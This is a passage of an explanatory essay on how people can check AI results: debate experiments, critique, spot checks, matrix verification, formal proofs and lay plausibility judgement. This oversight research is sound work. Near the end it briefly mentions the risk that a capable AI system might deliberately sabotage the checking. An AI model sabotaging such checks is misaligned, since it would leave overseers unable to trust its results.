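Debate has done better in more recent experiments with people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half sceptical, to judge claims about the disease before and after talking to AI advisers. Carro and colleagues had each participant judge a single question about lesser-known scientific and technological developments. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had people check AI-written sentences, with or without web evidence selected by another AI.

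| Experiment | Help | Right answers without it | Right answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Jain and colleagues | evidence only | 69.3% | 73.3% |

The single adviser is the closest of these to an ordinary chatbot. When Rahman's adviser argued for the wrong side, people who had been right kept their answer only 49% of the time. A real chatbot is right far more often than these advisers, whose side was chosen at random, so following it leads to fewer mistakes on average. But when it is wrong, the user still gets a one-sided argument for the wrong answer.

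Carro's result for debate is probably smaller than it looks. The people who read debates had started below the 50% that guessing between two options would give, so some of their gain may be a return to the average. They also ended only about nine points ahead of those with a single adviser, a gap that chance could explain in groups of about 90 and 80 people. However, confidence was a helpful sign of accuracy. Among people who had read a debate, including those who then discussed it in groups, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time.

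Jain and colleagues compared different kinds of help, focusing on 280 sentences where the AI checker was unsure and people were more accurate than it was. Showing people the evidence alone raised their accuracy when the AI's verdict was right and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but made people less accurate than they would have been alone when it was wrong. Debate had made a difference in the other two experiments, but a short debate between two AI cases made none here, possibly because each side made its case only once instead of over three rounds.

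The benefit disappeared as participants got more practice at checking, which helped them more than the assistant did. Their accuracy without help on the full set of sentences rose from 75% to 83%. After that, evidence no longer helped, and the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

People can sometimes judge an answer better than they could produce one. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people were worse than a small AI model at solving math problems from a Chinese university entrance exam. When they critiqued the model's answers instead, they were right more often than the model (53% vs. 46%), but still wrong almost half the time.

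Elasky and colleagues looked for a version of debate that takes fewer resources, using only AI systems as judges. Debate helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, and a single critique gave most of the benefit. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. Because no people served as judges, the study doesn't show whether they would check the objections too.

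None of these experiments was mainly about numbers, but a critic could be particularly useful for catching wrong ones. Few parents of a four-year-old know whether 15,000 units of dalteparin is a normal dose. If a second AI system points out that this is the dose for someone who weighs 150 kilograms, any of them can see that it is too much for their child.

### Splitting a result into parts

Users can do some of this themselves by asking for the parts of a result. Suppose an AI system estimates that a rise in the state pension will cost £26 billion a year. Hardly anyone has a feeling for that figure, but it may come from a simple sum:

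12.5 million pensioners × £40 a week × 52 weeks = £26 billion a year

Someone who follows the news can judge whether £40 a week is the rise under discussion and whether about a fifth of the population could be pensioners. But this check works only if those figures produced the total, so the user also has to do the multiplication.

Longer results have too many parts for a user to check them all. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a series of small checks justifies accepting a claim. In their example, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random and comparing each with the records. Because the choice is random, the AI cannot steer the organiser away from a fault.

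Random spot checks work better when faults are common. If 20 of 100 requirements fail, 14 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one fails, 14 checks have at most a 14% chance of finding it. Spot checks are therefore likely to expose careless work but will probably miss a single misplaced decimal point.

Some calculations allow a much better test. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two tables of 100 rows and 100 columns in the ordinary way takes a million multiplications. To test whether C is the product of A and B, the checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones and asks whether:

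A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes at most about 30,000 multiplications. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides differ at least half the time, so five rounds with fresh random columns miss an error at most once in 32.

More checks also give the person more chances to make a mistake. Someone who does each check correctly 98% of the time will complete 20 checks without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time, and a mistake may lead them to reject a sound result. Zhang and colleagues' theory allows for such mistakes, but their tests involved no people. They also mention a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw one step of an argument. Judgements of the same step varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that experts still disagree about some parts of a hard question after it is split, though splitting helps if people can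 judge each part more easily than the whole.

### Recalculation and proof

Redoing a calculation by another method requires no intuition. When the physicists' answers differed from Astra's, at least one answer had to be wrong, though the disagreement didn't show which. Users can get the same kind of warning by giving the question to a second AI system or an ordinary program.

Agreement between two systems is less informative, because they can share a mistake. Gemini and GLM come from different companies, yet both took formulas for five dimensions from the same paper. Two chatbots could also agree on the old deposit limit. Matching numbers do not prove that the reasoning is right, either. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems for AI, points out that a flawed derivation can still lead to the expected value.

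Mathematical proofs can be checked more strictly, using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. OpenAI released a formal proof of this kind with its AI-made solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. People can know that such a proof is correct without finding the result plausible or trusting the system that produced it.

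People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Zhang and colleagues note that a formal theorem may not match the original claim, in which case even a perfect proof is no use. A proof also can't establish the facts it starts from. A program can verify that a dose follows from a child's weight, but not that somebody typed the right weight.

### Whether lay judgement will still matter

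There is a fairly strong case that users' plausibility judgments won't help when AI works beyond their intuitions. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI checker judged 88% of the sentences correctly, while unpractised people judged 75% correctly. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges given human-like backgrounds and beliefs got 78.5% of the Covid claims right after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. If AI systems make fewer errors and find more of them, a lay user's objection will usually be a false alarm, and acting on it will do more harm than good.

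AI judges are not reliably better, though. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate made some weaker models worse, and one small model fell from 72% to 48%. Jain and colleagues had people with evidence judge the sentences the AI was unsure about, and the AI judge the rest. This combination reached 91.3%, more than either alone. Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary for other reasons too, including the risk that a capable AI system might deliberately sabotage the checking. These are reasons to keep trained or practised people involved, but they don't justify relying on a quick glance from any reader.

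The best argument for plausibility checks is that many calculations beyond a user's understanding produce familiar kinds of results, such as bills, doses and dates. A patient cannot judge a model of how the kidneys clear a drug, but will notice an instruction to take twelve tablets instead of one. A van driver who can't follow a route-planning program still knows that nobody makes 90 deliveries before noon.

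How much of an error remains at that point depends on the calculation. Suppose an AI system makes one component of a familiar bill ten times too large. If that component should be 30% of the total, the bill comes out at 3.7 times the correct amount, and in the model a user who knows the bill well would almost always object. If it should be 5%, the bill is 45% too high, and the user would object about a third of the time. If the AI makes that 5% component ten times too small, the total falls by less than 5% and nobody will notice.

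Some results never lead to a number that users can judge from experience, as with most of the physics problems, and others do so too late. The patient can question the twelve tablets before swallowing them, but a household whose heating system an AI has designed wrongly may not see an absurd number until the first winter bill, after it has paid for the boiler.
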